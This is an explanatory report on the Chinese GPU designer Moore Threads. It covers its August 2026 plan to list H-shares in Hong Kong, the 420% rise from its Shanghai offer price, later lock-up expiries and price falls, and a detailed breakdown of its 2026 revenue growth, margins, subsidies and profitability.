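# Moore Threads' plan to list its shares in Hong Kong

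## What is Moore Threads, and what did it announce in August 2026?

Moore Threads Technology (摩尔线程) is a Beijing company that designs graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel. GPUs were first used to draw images on a screen, because a computer can work out the colour of one point without waiting for the next. They have also become standard hardware for training and running AI models, which involves a huge number of simple calculations that can be done at the same time. The company's shares have traded on the Shanghai Stock Exchange since 5 December 2025. On the afternoon of 9 August 2026, Moore Threads announced that it would seek a second listing, in Hong Kong, and reported that revenue in the first half of the year had risen 147%.

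Zhang Jianzhong founded Moore Threads in October 2020, after running the China business of Nvidia, the American firm that leads the world market in GPUs. Zhang had spent more than 14 years at Nvidia, and several senior engineers from there joined him as co-founders, according to the Hong Kong news site HK01 (*A股上市首日飆4倍、「中國版英偉達」 摩爾線程擬來港掛牌*). At first the company relied on graphics chips, for games and other visual work. Its first two products, in March 2022, were a card for desktop computers and another for servers. It then turned to AI accelerators, which are chips meant mainly for AI. Customers use them to train large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) and to run finished models to answer requests, which is called inference.

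Moore Threads' turn to AI partly continued its earlier work. Its *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书* (2025), the prospectus for the Shanghai listing, describes the company's business since 2020 as building a "full-function GPU" of its own design, a chip that handles graphics as well as AI. The listed uses include AI, scientific computing and digital twins (computer simulations of real objects and places). Most of China's AI chip industry has moved towards custom chips made for one kind of job. The Next Web's *Moore Threads plans a Hong Kong listing after its shares surged 420%* attributes this shift to American export controls and says Moore Threads has stayed closer to the general-purpose GPU.

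### "China's Nvidia"

That choice and Zhang's career explain the nickname. Global Times' *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026) notes that people often call the company "China's Nvidia" or an "Nvidia alternative", and The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, routinely uses the first. The label is fair enough as far as the founders and the type of product are concerned.

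Moore Threads is small for a chip company and tiny beside Nvidia, with first-half revenue of 1.736 billion yuan (about 257 million US dollars), according to Global Times. It is not the largest Chinese firm in its field either. HK01 compared its revenue of roughly 700 million yuan in the first half of 2025 with 2.88 billion for Cambricon, a Chinese maker of specialised AI chips. (HK01 printed both as "this year's" figures in August 2026, but the 700 million comes from the 2025 prospectus.) Other competitors include Huawei and three younger GPU companies, Biren, Iluvatar CoreX and MetaX. In *摩尔线程20%跌停！2577万股周一解禁，12月还有1.86亿股待解禁*, the journalist 张雅琦 (Zhang Yaqi) groups these three with Moore Threads as the country's four main GPU makers and points out that all four remain small.

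Unlike Nvidia, which won its customers in open competition, Moore Threads has room in its market because export controls forced Nvidia out and buyers can no longer get the American hardware. Zhang has made this a selling point. At the December 2025 launch of a new generation of chips, covered in Bloomberg's *Ex-Nvidia Billionaire Unveils New AI Chips After China IPO Debut* (2025), Zhang hoped that Chinese developers would "no longer need to wait for advanced foreign products". But Washington's restrictions hurt Moore Threads as well. In 2023 the US government put the company on its Entity List, which bars suppliers from sending listed organisations controlled goods and technology without a licence. HK01 says the company lost access to advanced chip-making equipment and technology as a result.

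### Shares, prices and lock-ups

Moore Threads' Shanghai shares are A-shares, which are shares of mainland Chinese companies that trade in yuan in Shanghai, Shenzhen or Beijing. They trade on the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies, which admits some firms, including Moore Threads, before they have made a profit. *首次公开发行股票科创板上市公告书* (2025), the company's listing announcement, said that it would join the board's "growth tier" for companies with no profit at listing, and that ordinary investors would have to sign a statement of the risks before their first trade in that tier. The cover of the prospectus warns that STAR Market companies in general have heavy research spending, high business risk, unstable results and a high risk of delisting.

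None of this slowed the application. The exchange's listing committee approved it on 26 September 2025, only 88 days after the exchange accepted it. *Sci-Tech Innovation Accelerates Again* (Niu, 2025) quoted market observers who credited recent reforms of the STAR Market with quicker reviews. The China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) gave its consent on 29 October, and trading began five weeks later.

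In a listing of this kind, the company creates new shares and sells them to investors at a fixed offer price before trading begins. Moore Threads sold 70 million shares, about 15% of the 470 million then in existence, at about 114 yuan each, raising the nearly 8 billion yuan mentioned in press reports. Very few people get to buy at the offer price. Later buyers pay the market price, so a gain measured from 114 yuan applies only to investors who got shares in the sale.

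Many investors who received shares could not sell them immediately because of lock-ups, periods after a listing during which certain holders may not sell. The company's articles of association bar anyone who held shares before the listing from transferring them for one year. Institutions that bought in the offering had shorter lock-ups on part of their allotment. According to Caijing magazine's (财经杂志) *解禁日20%跌停，谁在卖出摩尔线程？* (2026), institutions took 39.2 million of the 70 million new shares, and nearly 94% of that portion went to a group made up mainly of mutual funds, the social security fund and pension funds. When trading opened, only about 29.4 million shares, or about 6% of the company, could be traded.

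Because so few Moore Threads shares were in circulation, the end of a lock-up on 7 September 2026 increased the tradable supply by 85% in a day, even though the 25.8 million shares released were only 5.48% of the company. The holders also had a strong incentive to sell. A semiconductor veteran interviewed for *摩尔线程绕不开“解禁潮”* (苏扬 [Su Yang], 2026) asked what else anyone would do if they had paid 114 yuan and could now get more than 400. The one-year lock-up on early investors is far bigger, covering about 186 million shares held by 47 investors, and it ends on 7 December 2026, as Caixin's (财新网) *摩尔线程近四成股本迎解禁 多家国资股东表态继续持有* (2026) reports. The tradable supply then grows to more than four times its previous size, though nearly half of the company's shares remain restricted. Several state-owned shareholders told the market beforehand that they intended to keep their stakes.

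H-shares are shares of a company incorporated in mainland China that trade in Hong Kong. A company that also has A-shares, which trade on the mainland, is still one company with one board and one set of profits. Under Moore Threads' *《公司章程（草案）》修订对照表* (2026), a table of amendments to its draft articles, each share would carry one vote. Where a change to shareholders' rights needs the consent of a class of shares, A-shares and H-shares would count as the same class, so neither group of holders would get a separate vote. A clearing house in Shanghai keeps the A-shares, while the register of H-shareholders would be in Hong Kong.

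An owner of A-shares cannot sell them in Hong Kong as H-shares, so the two prices can differ even though each share represents the same fraction of the same business. The two markets also have different buyers. Foreigners can already buy some A-shares through a trading link between the Hong Kong and mainland exchanges, but Hong Kong is the easier route for most of them. The Next Web slightly overstates this difference when it calls Hong Kong a place where foreign investors "can actually buy into" the company.

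### The August announcement

Moore Threads' board approved the Hong Kong plan on Friday 7 August 2026, and the company published it on Sunday 9 August. Securities Times (证券时报) reported it at 4 p.m. that day in *摩尔线程：筹划发行H股股票并在港交所主板上市*, twenty minutes after the newspaper's item on the half-year results. TechNode, a site that covers Chinese technology, dates the disclosure to 10 August, probably because the company's documents appeared in print that Monday.

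Moore Threads proposed to issue H-shares and apply to list them on the Main Board, the Hong Kong exchange's principal market. According to the summary in TMTPost's (钛媒体) *摩尔线程：筹划发行H股股票并在港交所主板上市*, the company would choose a suitable time and "issue window" while the shareholders' authorisation remained in force, or during any extension they agreed to. Shareholders still had to vote on the plan, and government bodies and regulators had to register or approve it. The company had not settled the details, and it cautioned that there was major uncertainty over whether the sale would happen. HK01 also quotes the company's undertaking to fully consider existing shareholders' interests and capital market conditions at home and abroad when choosing the timing. The Standard adds that Moore Threads was already in talks with the banks and other advisers who prepare a listing.

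The draft articles include a new sentence on the Hong Kong listing, with blanks for the date of registration with the CSRC, the number of H-shares and the first day of trading. The figure for registered capital, previously 470,028,217 yuan, is also blank because it depends on how many new shares the company sells. Other amendments are already specific: the board would meet at least four times a year instead of two, with 14 days' notice instead of 10, and shareholders would get 21 days' notice of the annual meeting instead of 20. These small changes suggest that the company's lawyers had begun adapting it to Hong Kong's rules before anyone had set the size or date of the listing.

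According to Zhitong Finance's *Moore Thread (688795.SH) plans to go public in Hong Kong* (2026), the company said it planned the listing to deepen its international strategy, attract research and management talent, and improve its governance and competitiveness. These reasons do not include raising money, but Caixin Global's *Moore Threads Plans Hong Kong Listing to Fuel AI Chip Push* (2026) emphasized it, describing the plan as a sign of how much capital Chinese chip designers need.

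Two figures dominated the coverage, and both need scrutiny. The Next Web reports that the share price rose more than 420% between the Shanghai debut and August, while The Standard reports that rise for the first day of trading alone. Revenue grew 147% in the first half of 2026, but from a much lower base a year earlier, and the company still made a small net loss.

### Timeline

- 5 December 2025: Moore Threads' A-shares begin trading on the STAR Market.
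- 20 December 2025: Zhang presents a new generation of chips at a company event in Beijing.
- Late April 2026: in Moore Threads' *2025年年度报告* (2026), its annual report, the company gives 2025 revenue of 1.51 billion yuan and a net loss of 1.0 billion.
- 27 April 2026: the first-quarter report from Moore Threads (2026) appears in print, with revenue of 738 million yuan and a net profit of 29 million.
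- 5 June 2026: a six-month lock-up ends on 843,100 shares.
- 7 August 2026: the board approves the plan to list in Hong Kong.
- 9 August 2026: the company publishes the plan and its half-year results.
- 7 September 2026: a nine-month lock-up ends on 25.8 million shares, and the price falls 20% in one day to 415.49 yuan.
- 8 September 2026: a confidential application in Hong Kong, one made without publishing the draft prospectus, comes to light through the International Financing Review, as The Standard's *Nvidia-like Chinese AI chipmaker Moore Threads files for US$1b Hong Kong IPO* relates.
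- 29 October 2026: Caixin reports a large rise in third-quarter revenue.
- 24 November 2026: the company announces that it will spend between 500 million and 1 billion yuan on buying back its own shares for staff schemes, at no more than 511 yuan each.
- 7 December 2026: the one-year lock-up ends on about 186 million shares, 39.55% of the company.

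## What does the 420% share rise measure, and what has happened to the price since?

The 420% in the August headlines is the rise from 114.28 yuan, the price investors paid for new shares in the Shanghai offering, to about 598 yuan, the price when Moore Threads announced its Hong Kong plan. Nearly all the gain came on the first day of trading, 5 December 2025. Someone who bought at that day's closing price had made nothing by August and had lost about half their money by late November 2026.

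The Standard's *Nvidia-like Chinese AI chipmaker Moore Threads eyes Hong Kong IPO* (2026) gives a closing price of 597.9 yuan for Friday 7 August, the last trading day before the announcement. That is 423% above the offer price. The shares closed at 600.50 yuan on their first day of trading, 425% above the offer price, so the price fell by 0.4% over the eight months between the two dates. Reports of a 420% rise on the first day and of a 420% rise since the listing are therefore both correct, provided that "since the listing" means since the offer price.

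The evidence better supports a first-day close of 600.50 yuan than The Standard's figure of 605 yuan, which would be a rise of 429%. Xu (2025), in *Moore Threads Soars Over Fivefold as ‘China’s Nvidia’ Makes Shanghai Trading Debut*, reported the 600.50 yuan close on the day. The article also gave a market value of about 282 billion yuan, which matches 470 million shares at that price. Bloomberg's first-day rise of 425%, which HK01 relayed, also matches 600.50 yuan rather than 605.

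People who bought earlier in the first session did worse than those who waited for the close. *Moore Threads soars fivefold on STAR Market debut* (Gao and Li, 2025) reports that the shares opened at 650 yuan and briefly reached 688. By 7 August, those who bought at 650 were down 8%, and those who bought at 688 were down 13%. Most investors who bought in before the listing had gained more than 420%, but only on paper, because their lock-ups still had months or years to run.

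### The Shanghai offering

Moore Threads was making a loss, so it applied to the STAR Market under a standard that does not require a profit. The standard requires an expected market value of at least 1.5 billion yuan, revenue of at least 200 million yuan in the latest year, and research spending of at least 15% of revenue over three years. The company easily met all three requirements, and its research spending from 2022 to 2024 was more than six times its revenue.

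The listing committee's 88-day review was the shortest for any STAR Market candidate in 2025, according to *估值高达537亿元 摩尔线程靠啥撑？* (2025), a feature in 重庆商报 (Chongqing Business Daily). The whole review, up to the CSRC's consent, took 122 days. Moore Threads and its lead underwriter, CITIC Securities, then asked professional investors what they would pay and set the price at 114.28 yuan a share. They weighed the bids against the market prices of similar companies, market conditions, the company's need for money and the risk that the underwriters would be left with unsold shares, according to *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市发行结果公告* (2025), the company's announcement of the offering results.

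The offer price was not obviously low. It valued Moore Threads at 53.7 billion yuan and was 53% above the 74.64 yuan a share that investors had paid in the last private funding round a year earlier. The valuation was about 122 times 2024 revenue, compared with an average of 111 for six comparable companies, and the listing announcement warned buyers that the price could fall for this reason.

The 70 million new shares went to three groups:

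- Ten strategic investors took 14 million shares, all under lock-ups of one or two years. They included a fund for the company's own executives and staff, the investment arm of China Telecom, a subsidiary of the delivery company Meituan, and a state-backed insurance fund that put in 500 million yuan.
- Institutions took 39.2 million. Wallstreetcn's *4.82 million investors rushed to buy Moore Threads, who got the shares?* (2025) counted 267 of them, with bids for 70.4 billion shares.
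- Members of the public took 16.8 million through a lottery.

Press reports correctly give two figures for demand in the lottery, "4,000 times" and 2,751 times, which are based on different numbers of shares. The company first set aside 11.2 million shares for the public, and applicants asked for 4,126 times that number. Under the terms of the offering, such heavy demand shifted another 5.6 million shares from the institutions to the public. Applications were 2,751 times this larger pool, an allotment rate of 0.036%.

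These multiples overstate the money behind the applications. An applicant had to own other Shanghai shares but paid for the new ones only after winning, so it cost nothing to ask for many. About 4.83 million investors applied for 33,600 lots of 500 shares, or one lot for every 144 applicants. The average applicant asked for about 19 lots. A winner paid 57,140 yuan for a lot worth 300,250 yuan at the first day's close. Even so, a few winners never paid, and CITIC had to buy the 29,302 shares they left.

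Of the 8 billion yuan raised, Moore Threads kept 7.58 billion after costs, mostly underwriting fees. The first-day rise of about 486 yuan a share added nothing to that. It gave the investors who had received the 70 million shares a gain of 34 billion yuan, more than four times what the company had raised. Moore Threads could probably have sold the shares for well over 114 yuan each, but it could not simply have asked for 600, because that price came from trading in a small fraction of its shares.

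### Why the shares rose fivefold in a day

The company and its underwriter set the offer price by asking institutions what they would pay, and institutions want to buy cheaply. Those institutions had bid for far more shares than they got, and nearly 4.8 million members of the public had applied and got none. From 5 December, all of them could compete for shares in the first Chinese GPU maker to list. They could also do so with borrowed money, because the exchange allows margin trading in STAR Market shares from the first day.

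Buyers were competing for only 29.4 million shares, made up of the lottery shares and about 12.6 million from the institutions' portion. At the closing price, these were worth about 17.6 billion yuan. The company's market value of 282 billion yuan was that price multiplied by all 470 million shares, including the 94% that nobody could sell.

A STAR Market share can normally rise or fall by no more than 20% in a day, but no limit applies in its first five trading days. That exemption explains the speed of the rise better than its size. Under the 20% limit, the price would have needed ten straight days of rises, nearly all at the maximum, to get from 114 yuan to 600.

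HK01, following Bloomberg, describes the 425% as the largest first-day rise for a big offering since China reformed its listing rules in 2019. Other companies have had similar debuts. In July 2026 the memory-chip maker CXMT was up 531% by the midday break on its first day on the STAR Market, according to China Daily's *CXMT debuts as most valuable A-share stock, surpassing Intel in market value* (2026). CXMT was then worth 3.66 trillion yuan, so large companies can have such jumps too. A first-day jump of this size is better evidence that offer prices on the STAR Market are low than that a particular company is good.

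### From 941 yuan to about 305

The shares kept rising for four more sessions and peaked at 941.08 yuan on 11 December 2025, the last day without a price limit, when the company's market value reached 442 billion yuan. That evening Moore Threads warned that the shares had far outpaced the STAR Market's indexes, according to Caixin's *Chinese GPU-Maker Warns Stock Surge Won’t Last Forever* (2025). According to a report by 陳韋廷 for the Taiwanese financial site 鉅亨網 (cnyes), the company added that its business had not changed significantly, that its newest chips had not yet earned any revenue, and that an upcoming conference for software developers would not affect results in the short term.

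In the table below, the prices for 4 September, 11 September and 27 November 2026 are calculated from other figures in the press.

| Date | Price (yuan) | Against the offer price | Against the first-day close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2025, close | 600.50 | +425% | – |
| 11 December 2025, peak | 941.08 | +723% | +57% |
| 7 August 2026, close | 597.90 | +423% | −0.4% |
| 4 September 2026, close | about 519 | +354% | −14% |
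| 7 September 2026, close | 415.48 | +264% | −31% |
| 8 September 2026, close | about 400 | +250% | −33% |
| 11 September 2026 | about 358 | +213% | −40% |
| 23 November 2026, morning | 266.58 | +133% | −56% |
| 27 November 2026, close | about 305 | +167% | −49% |

The shares had lost 13% in the four weeks after the Hong Kong announcement, before the nine-month lock-up ended on Monday 7 September. That day they opened at 498 yuan, about 4% down, and soon fell to 415.48, the lowest price the 20% daily limit allowed. At that price the institutions still had a paper profit of 264%, according to Yicai's *Moore Threads Falls by Limit After Chinese GPU Maker’s First Share Unlock* (2026). A daily limit can postpone part of a fall, because nobody can sell below that day's minimum price until the next session. The shares lost another 3.7% on Tuesday. By Friday 11 September the company's market value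 was 168.2 billion yuan, according to a Taiwanese report, 聯合新聞網's *陸製GPU第一股摩爾線程傳申請在港上市 要募資10億美元* (2026). That was 31% lower than a week earlier.

Moore Threads told Chinese media that the drop was mainly due to an increase in tradable shares and that its business was sound. Global Times' *Moore Threads' share decline* gave the same explanation. An investor in private companies told Su Yang that institutions treat shares allotted in an offering as a quick trade and would have sold regardless of the results. Another investor, who follows the chip industry, thought the fall was justified because Chinese AI chips cost too much for what they can do.

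The extra supply explains the fall on 7 September well. It does not fully explain why MetaX, whose own lock-ups had not yet ended, also fell that day, by more than 11% at one point, as Zhang Yaqi reported. MetaX's shareholders may have been anticipating the same problem. Nor does the extra supply explain why Moore Threads fell by another third over the next eleven weeks, from 400 yuan to 267, when no large block of its shares came free and it reported a profitable third quarter. Some holders were probably selling ahead of the much bigger release in December. The wider market was also weak, with the main Shanghai index falling in both September and October, according to *《Ａ股行情》滬綜指放量收升1.89%，本月漲2.1%，兩市成交重上2萬億*, a report from the Hong Kong financial news service 經濟通. It is impossible to tell from the price alone how much each cause contributed.

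The figure of 305 yuan for 27 November comes from 聯合新聞網's *大陸A股將迎解禁高峰 市值衝2.36兆元*, which valued the Moore Threads shares due for release in December at 56.7 billion yuan. Dividing that by 185.9 million shares gives the price. The date makes the share price look strong, because the STAR 50, an index of 50 large companies on the board, rose 15.07% that day, just after China's cabinet, the State Council, promised support for the stock market. 中金在线's *科创50，今日涨幅居历史第三* (2026) called it the third-largest daily rise in the index's history and listed Moore Threads among the chip companies behind it. The index gained another 5.6% on Monday 30 November, according to the Singapore newspaper 联合早报 (Lianhe Zaobao).

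### The December release

The one-year lock-up on about 186 million shares ran to Saturday 5 December 2026, so their release moved to Monday 7 December. 东方财富网's *摩尔线程：1.86亿股限售股将于12月7日上市流通* (2026) reports that 38 shareholders from before the listing hold 173 million, and nine strategic investors from the offering hold the other 12.6 million.

According to Caixin, the number of tradable shares rises from about 55 million to 241 million, or 4.37 times as many. (September's press reports gave 56 million instead of 55 million, and the difference matches the 843,100 shares released in June.) 中财网's *[快讯]摩尔线程-U18590万限售股12月7日解禁* (2026) puts the new shares at 632.71% of those already tradable, but it divides by the 29.4 million that could trade on the first day in 2025. The new shares are about 337% of the number tradable just before the release.

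Zhang and the holding companies under the founder's control own 30.9% of Moore Threads. Their shares are still locked up, and they have promised to extend the lock-up by a year if the company has not had a profitable full year by the end of 2027. Investors from the last private round must keep their shares until late 2027, three years after they acquired them.

The early backers who can now sell have made far more than the institutions that sold in September. Shenzhen Minghao, the largest outside shareholder, invested about 80 million yuan. Xu valued its stake at 2.3 billion yuan on the day of the listing, a 28-fold gain, using the offer price. At the first day's close the stake was worth about 12 billion yuan. Even at 305 yuan a share it is worth about 6 billion, some 76 times the investment. An owner with a gain that large can sell well below the market price and still make a large profit.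 A semiconductor veteran who spoke to Su Yang was less worried about December and described these holders as long-term capital.

The reassurances that some holders gave on 6 December vary in strength, as National Business Daily's *摩尔线程近四成股份明日解禁，多家国资及产业资本股东表态继续持有* (2026) relays them:

- A China Mobile fund said that it had no plan to sell for now.
- 惠山国控, a state-owned investment company from the city of Wuxi, spoke of staying with Moore Threads as a long-term investor and did not mention selling.
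- Five others, among them the investment arms of China Telecom and China Merchants, said that they would keep holding, and that any future sale would be orderly and take account of its effect on the market.

Holders who promise to sell in an orderly way can still sell. The China Mobile fund made the strongest statement, but it described only a present intention and didn't commit to holding its shares until a particular date. These seven holders are also fairly small. They have about 16 million of the 186 million shares, less than 9%, according to the offering documents and assuming that the China Mobile fund is the one in the shareholder list. The four largest holders in the release, none of them among the seven, are Shenzhen Minghao, Guosheng Capital, Sequoia's Chinese fund and an investment firm called 沛县乾曜. Together they have 41% of the shares.

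Larger commitments by shareholders not to sell have had mixed results at other Chinese AI companies. When a lock-up at the language-model developer Zhipu ended in July 2026, nearly 70% of its cornerstone investors (large buyers who commit to an offering in advance) said they would hold for the long term, and the shares rose 13% that day. At its rival MiniMax, more than 80% of early and cornerstone shareholders agreed to keep their shares locked up, but the price fell sharply on the first trading day after the lock-up ended.

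Moore Threads also has 12 months to carry out the share buyback that it announced in November. Zhang proposed it on the evening of Friday 20 November, but the proposal did not lift the price at first. 經濟通's *《Ａ股焦點》摩爾線程跌1.5%，董事長提議最高10億元回購股份* (2026) reported that the shares were down 1.5% at 266.58 yuan on Monday morning. The buyback's price ceiling of 511 yuan was nearly twice the market price at the time, but a ceiling is weak evidence of what the board thinks the shares are worth. At 305 yuan, the maximum budget of 1 billion yuan would buy about 3.3 million shares, less than 2% of the number that become free to trade on 7 December. Employees who receive the repurchased shares through the staff schemes could eventually sell them.

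## Where did the revenue growth come from, and is the company profitable?

Nearly all of Moore Threads' revenue growth in 2026 came from AI hardware for data centres. The company made a small loss in the first half of the year and a small profit in the third quarter. Over the nine months, it made a profit of 37.7 million yuan on revenue of 3.29 billion. Without government subsidies and investment gains, it would have lost 131 million yuan over that period, although it would still have made 20 million in the third quarter.

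### The first half of 2026

The table compares the main figures from the first-half accounts for 2026 and 2025, in millions of yuan. The 2026 figures come from Yicai's *摩尔线程，半年度营收翻倍* (2026), and several of the 2025 figures are calculated from the published growth rates. Direct costs are what the company pays for the goods it sells, and gross profit is revenue minus direct costs. The adjusted loss excludes one-off items such as certain subsidies and investment gains.

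| | First half 2025 | First half 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 702 | 1,736 | +147% |
| Direct costs | 217 | 748 | +245% |
| Gross profit | 485 | 989 | +104% |
| Research and development | 557 | 769 | +38% |
| Selling | 71 | 158 | +121% |
| Administration | 153 | 151 | −1% |
| Finance, mainly loan interest | 19 | 30 | +58% |
| Net loss | 271 | 12 | −96% |
| Adjusted loss | 317 | 151 | −52% |

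The loss shrank because gross profit grew by about 504 million yuan, while spending on research, selling, administration and finance grew by only about 308 million. Selling costs more than doubled as the company built up its sales team and customer service.

Moore Threads spent 44% of its revenue on research, a very high share, though down from 79% a year earlier. It records all of this spending as an immediate expense. 卜淑情 (Bu Shuqing, 2026), in *摩尔线程Q3营收同比增长1773.9%，归母净利润4926万元扭亏为盈*, found that the company's total research spending matches the research expense in its accounts. Accounting rules let companies record some development spending as an asset and expense it over later years, which would have made the loss look smaller.

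Data-centre products brought in 97.53% of first-half revenue, or about 1.69 billion yuan, according to *摩尔线程首份半年报* (张永堃 [Zhang Yongkun], 2026), a column on the technology site DoNews. That leaves about 43 million yuan for everything else, including desktop graphics cards. Zhang argues that, judged by its income, the "full-function GPU" company is a maker of AI accelerators.

Moore Threads attributed the growth to the AI boom, strong demand for its type of GPU, and rising sales of its computing clusters, which are large groups of connected servers sold as complete systems. Its rivals' results support the AI boom explanation. Global Times reported that Cambricon's first-half revenue rose 108%, and that Enflame, another Chinese AI chip company, expected a rise of 259% to 289%. Moore Threads' growth fell between the two, so much of it probably reflects a market in which nearly every Chinese supplier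 is selling more.

Revenue also grew from a small base, rising from 124 million yuan in 2023 to 438 million in 2024 and 1.51 billion in 2025. Revenue in the first half of 2026 exceeded that of all of 2025, according to 联合早报's *摩尔线程上半年营收飙升147% 寻求赴港上市* (2026).

### Large orders and uneven quarters

In the third quarter of 2026, revenue was 1.552 billion yuan, 1,774% more than a year earlier. That growth rate is misleading because revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was only 83 million yuan, compared with 413 million the quarter before and 721 million the quarter after. If revenue in the third quarter of 2025 had matched the average of those two quarters, the growth rate would have been 174%.

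The next table gives quarterly results in millions of yuan. The 2025 revenue, profit and cash figures come from Moore Threads' annual report. Most of the gross margins (gross profit as a share of revenue) and the last two cash-flow figures come from subtracting one published total from another.

| Quarter | Revenue | Gross margin | Net profit | Adjusted profit | Operating cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
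| Q1 2025 | 289 | 78% | −112 | −136 | −752 |
| Q2 2025 | 413 | 63% | −158 | −181 | −412 |
| Q3 2025 | 83 | about 0% | −453 | −470 | −335 |
| Q4 2025 | 721 | 70% | −277 | −302 | −1,457 |
| Q1 2026 | 738 | 67% | 29 | −54 | −1,487 |
| Q2 2026 | 999 | 49% | −41 | −97 | −682 |
| Q3 2026 | 1,552 | 50% | 49 | 20 | −1,140 |

Growth from one quarter to the next is a better guide than the 1,774%. Revenue rose 35% in the second quarter of 2026 and 55% in the third. It has risen for four quarters in a row and totaled 4.01 billion yuan over the twelve months to September.

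A weak quarter can still bring Moore Threads a large loss. The company earned only 5.5% of its 2025 revenue between July and September, and 48% between October and December. In the third quarter, it made almost no gross profit but had to keep paying its engineers and other staff, and it lost 453 million yuan.

Uneven sales are normal for a company that sells a few very large systems. In the first quarter of 2026, Moore Threads won a single cluster order worth 660 million yuan, according to 环球网's *摩尔线程一季报* (2026). That order equals 44% of its revenue for all of 2025. If a customer that large takes delivery a month late, the sale can move into the next quarter, which can turn a profit into a loss. If the customer goes to Huawei or Cambricon instead, Moore Threads has to find many smaller buyers to replace the order.

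In its explanation of its third-quarter results, relayed by National Business Daily's *摩尔线程：第三季度净利润为4926.04万元 同比环比均扭亏为盈* (2026), Moore Threads lists six groups of customers: internet and cloud companies; firms that sell AI output by the token (the small unit of text that a language model processes); AI start-ups; telecoms operators and computing centres; research bodies and government; and other industries. Even with this range of customers, the company could still depend on one or two buyers for most of its income.

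The next big project could increase that dependence. Moore Threads and JD Cloud, the cloud-computing arm of the online retailer JD.com, plan to build a 100,000-GPU cluster, according to 东方财富网's *摩尔线程三季度营收15.5亿元同比增超17倍，实现单季度扣非盈利* (2026).

### Why the gross margin fell

聯合新聞網 reported that Moore Threads' gross margin fell from 69.16% in the first half of 2025 to 56.95% a year later. At the earlier margin, the company would have made another 212 million yuan of gross profit in the first half of 2026, enough to turn its adjusted loss of 151 million yuan into a profit of about 61 million.

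The margin also fell more suddenly than the half-year figures show, from 67% in the first quarter of 2026 to about 49% in the second. Direct costs were 241 million yuan in the first quarter and 748 million in the half-year, which leaves 507 million for the second quarter, on revenue of 999 million.

The same calculation gives a third-quarter margin of about 50%. Bu gives direct costs of 1.522 billion yuan for the nine months, which leaves about 774 million for the third quarter, when revenue was 1.552 billion. The margin therefore fell by 18 percentage points between the first and second quarters and then levelled off. The official nine-month figure of 53.71% is higher only because it includes the first quarter, when the margin was much higher.

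Moore Threads attributes its lower profit margin to rising raw material prices across the chip industry. The DoNews column puts more weight on the company's shift from selling cards to selling whole clusters. Moore Threads designs the GPUs in a cluster but has to buy the servers and network equipment from other firms, and it earns less on those, so each sale is larger but a smaller share of it is profit.

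The column cites the margin on data-centre products, still 57.4%, as evidence that the products themselves have not become less competitive. This is weak evidence because those products make up 97.5% of revenue, so their margin must be close to the whole company's and must also have fallen sharply. Bu adds two other possible causes, lower selling prices and a different mix of customers, and notes that the accounts do not break the margin down by product.

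If component prices are the main cause of the lower margin, it may recover, because those prices could come down again. If clusters are the main cause, the margin could stay around 50% for as long as clusters remain the main business. The sudden drop in the second quarter fits either explanation, since one large cluster delivery or a jump in memory chip prices could have caused it.

### The reported loss and the adjusted loss

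The first-half net loss of 11.6 million yuan looks close to break-even. The adjusted loss was 13 times as large. It is possible to check this from the later results: Moore Threads had an adjusted loss of 131 million yuan over nine months and an adjusted profit of 20 million in the third quarter, so it must have lost about 151 million in the first half. Yicai gives the same figure from the first-half report, along with the items that make up the difference:

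- Government subsidies added 88.2 million yuan.
- Gains on financial assets, from changes in their value and from selling them, added 59.5 million.
- Other one-off items took away about 8.5 million.

Both versions of profit include the interest Moore Threads earns on bank deposits minus the interest it pays on loans, so deposit interest doesn't contribute to the difference between them. In the first quarter, the company earned 9.2 million yuan in interest and paid 18.6 million, according to its first-quarter report.

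The subsidies also explain why the company made a profit in the first quarter and a loss in the second. It received 70 million of the 88 million yuan in the first quarter, which turned an adjusted loss of 54 million into a net profit of 29 million. In the second quarter, subsidies fell to about 18 million and the adjusted loss grew to 97 million, even though sales rose 35%.

One-off subsidies are hard to predict, so it makes sense to leave them out when judging the business. Moore Threads received 30 million yuan in such subsidies in 2023, 15 million in 2024 and 29 million in 2025. In six months of 2026, it received three times as much as in all of 2025.

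聯合新聞網 reported in September that critics attributed a considerable part of the improvement in results to subsidies and financial gains. The accounts support this. The net loss shrank by 259 million yuan between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, while the adjusted loss shrank by 166 million. The remaining 93 million, or 36% of the improvement, came from larger one-off gains, but nearly two-thirds came from the business itself.

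Moore Threads also publishes a more flattering figure, a first-half profit of 83.5 million yuan before the cost of paying staff in shares. Such pay uses no cash, but existing shareholders bear the cost because each of their shares then represents a smaller part of the company. Even after adding the 95 million yuan of share-based pay back to the adjusted result, the business lost about 56 million yuan in the first half.

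### The first adjusted profit

Net profit and adjusted profit both improved in the third quarter, to 49.3 million yuan and 20.1 million yuan. It was the company's first quarterly adjusted profit, according to 东方财富网.

Bu points out that total operating costs over the nine months, 3.369 billion yuan, were higher than revenue, so the company depended on other income for its nine-month profit. In the third quarter, however, revenue must have exceeded costs by about 40 million yuan, since the shortfall narrowed from about 120 million yuan in the first half to 80 million over the nine months.

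The adjusted profit of 20 million yuan was only 1.3% of the quarter's revenue, so a fall of 1.5 percentage points in gross margin would have turned it into a loss. Research spending was 571 million yuan, 88% more than a year earlier and 43% more than in the second quarter. The company attributed the increase to faster work on its next generation of chips.

Cambricon's results show what Moore Threads could earn if it were larger. In the first half of 2026, Cambricon's gross margin was 55.25%, slightly lower than Moore Threads' 56.95%, but its adjusted profit was about 36% of revenue, according to the DoNews column. Other costs, measured as the gap between gross profit and adjusted profit, were about 1.14 billion yuan at Moore Threads and about 1.15 billion at Cambricon, but Cambricon had revenue of 6 billion yuan, compared with 1.74 billion at Moore Threads.

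Sales growth can therefore make Moore Threads properly profitable, provided that its gross margin holds and other costs grow more slowly than sales. In the third quarter, the company had about 757 million yuan of costs to cover out of its gross profit. At a gross margin of 50%, it needs revenue of about 1.5 billion yuan a quarter to break even on the adjusted measure. If revenue fell back to the second quarter's 1 billion yuan and those costs stayed the same, the company would lose more than 250 million yuan in a quarter.

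### Why cash is flowing out

Moore Threads' operations used 3.309 billion yuan in cash over the first nine months of 2026, according to IT之家 (2026), a Chinese technology news site. The company reported a net profit of 37.7 million yuan for the same period.

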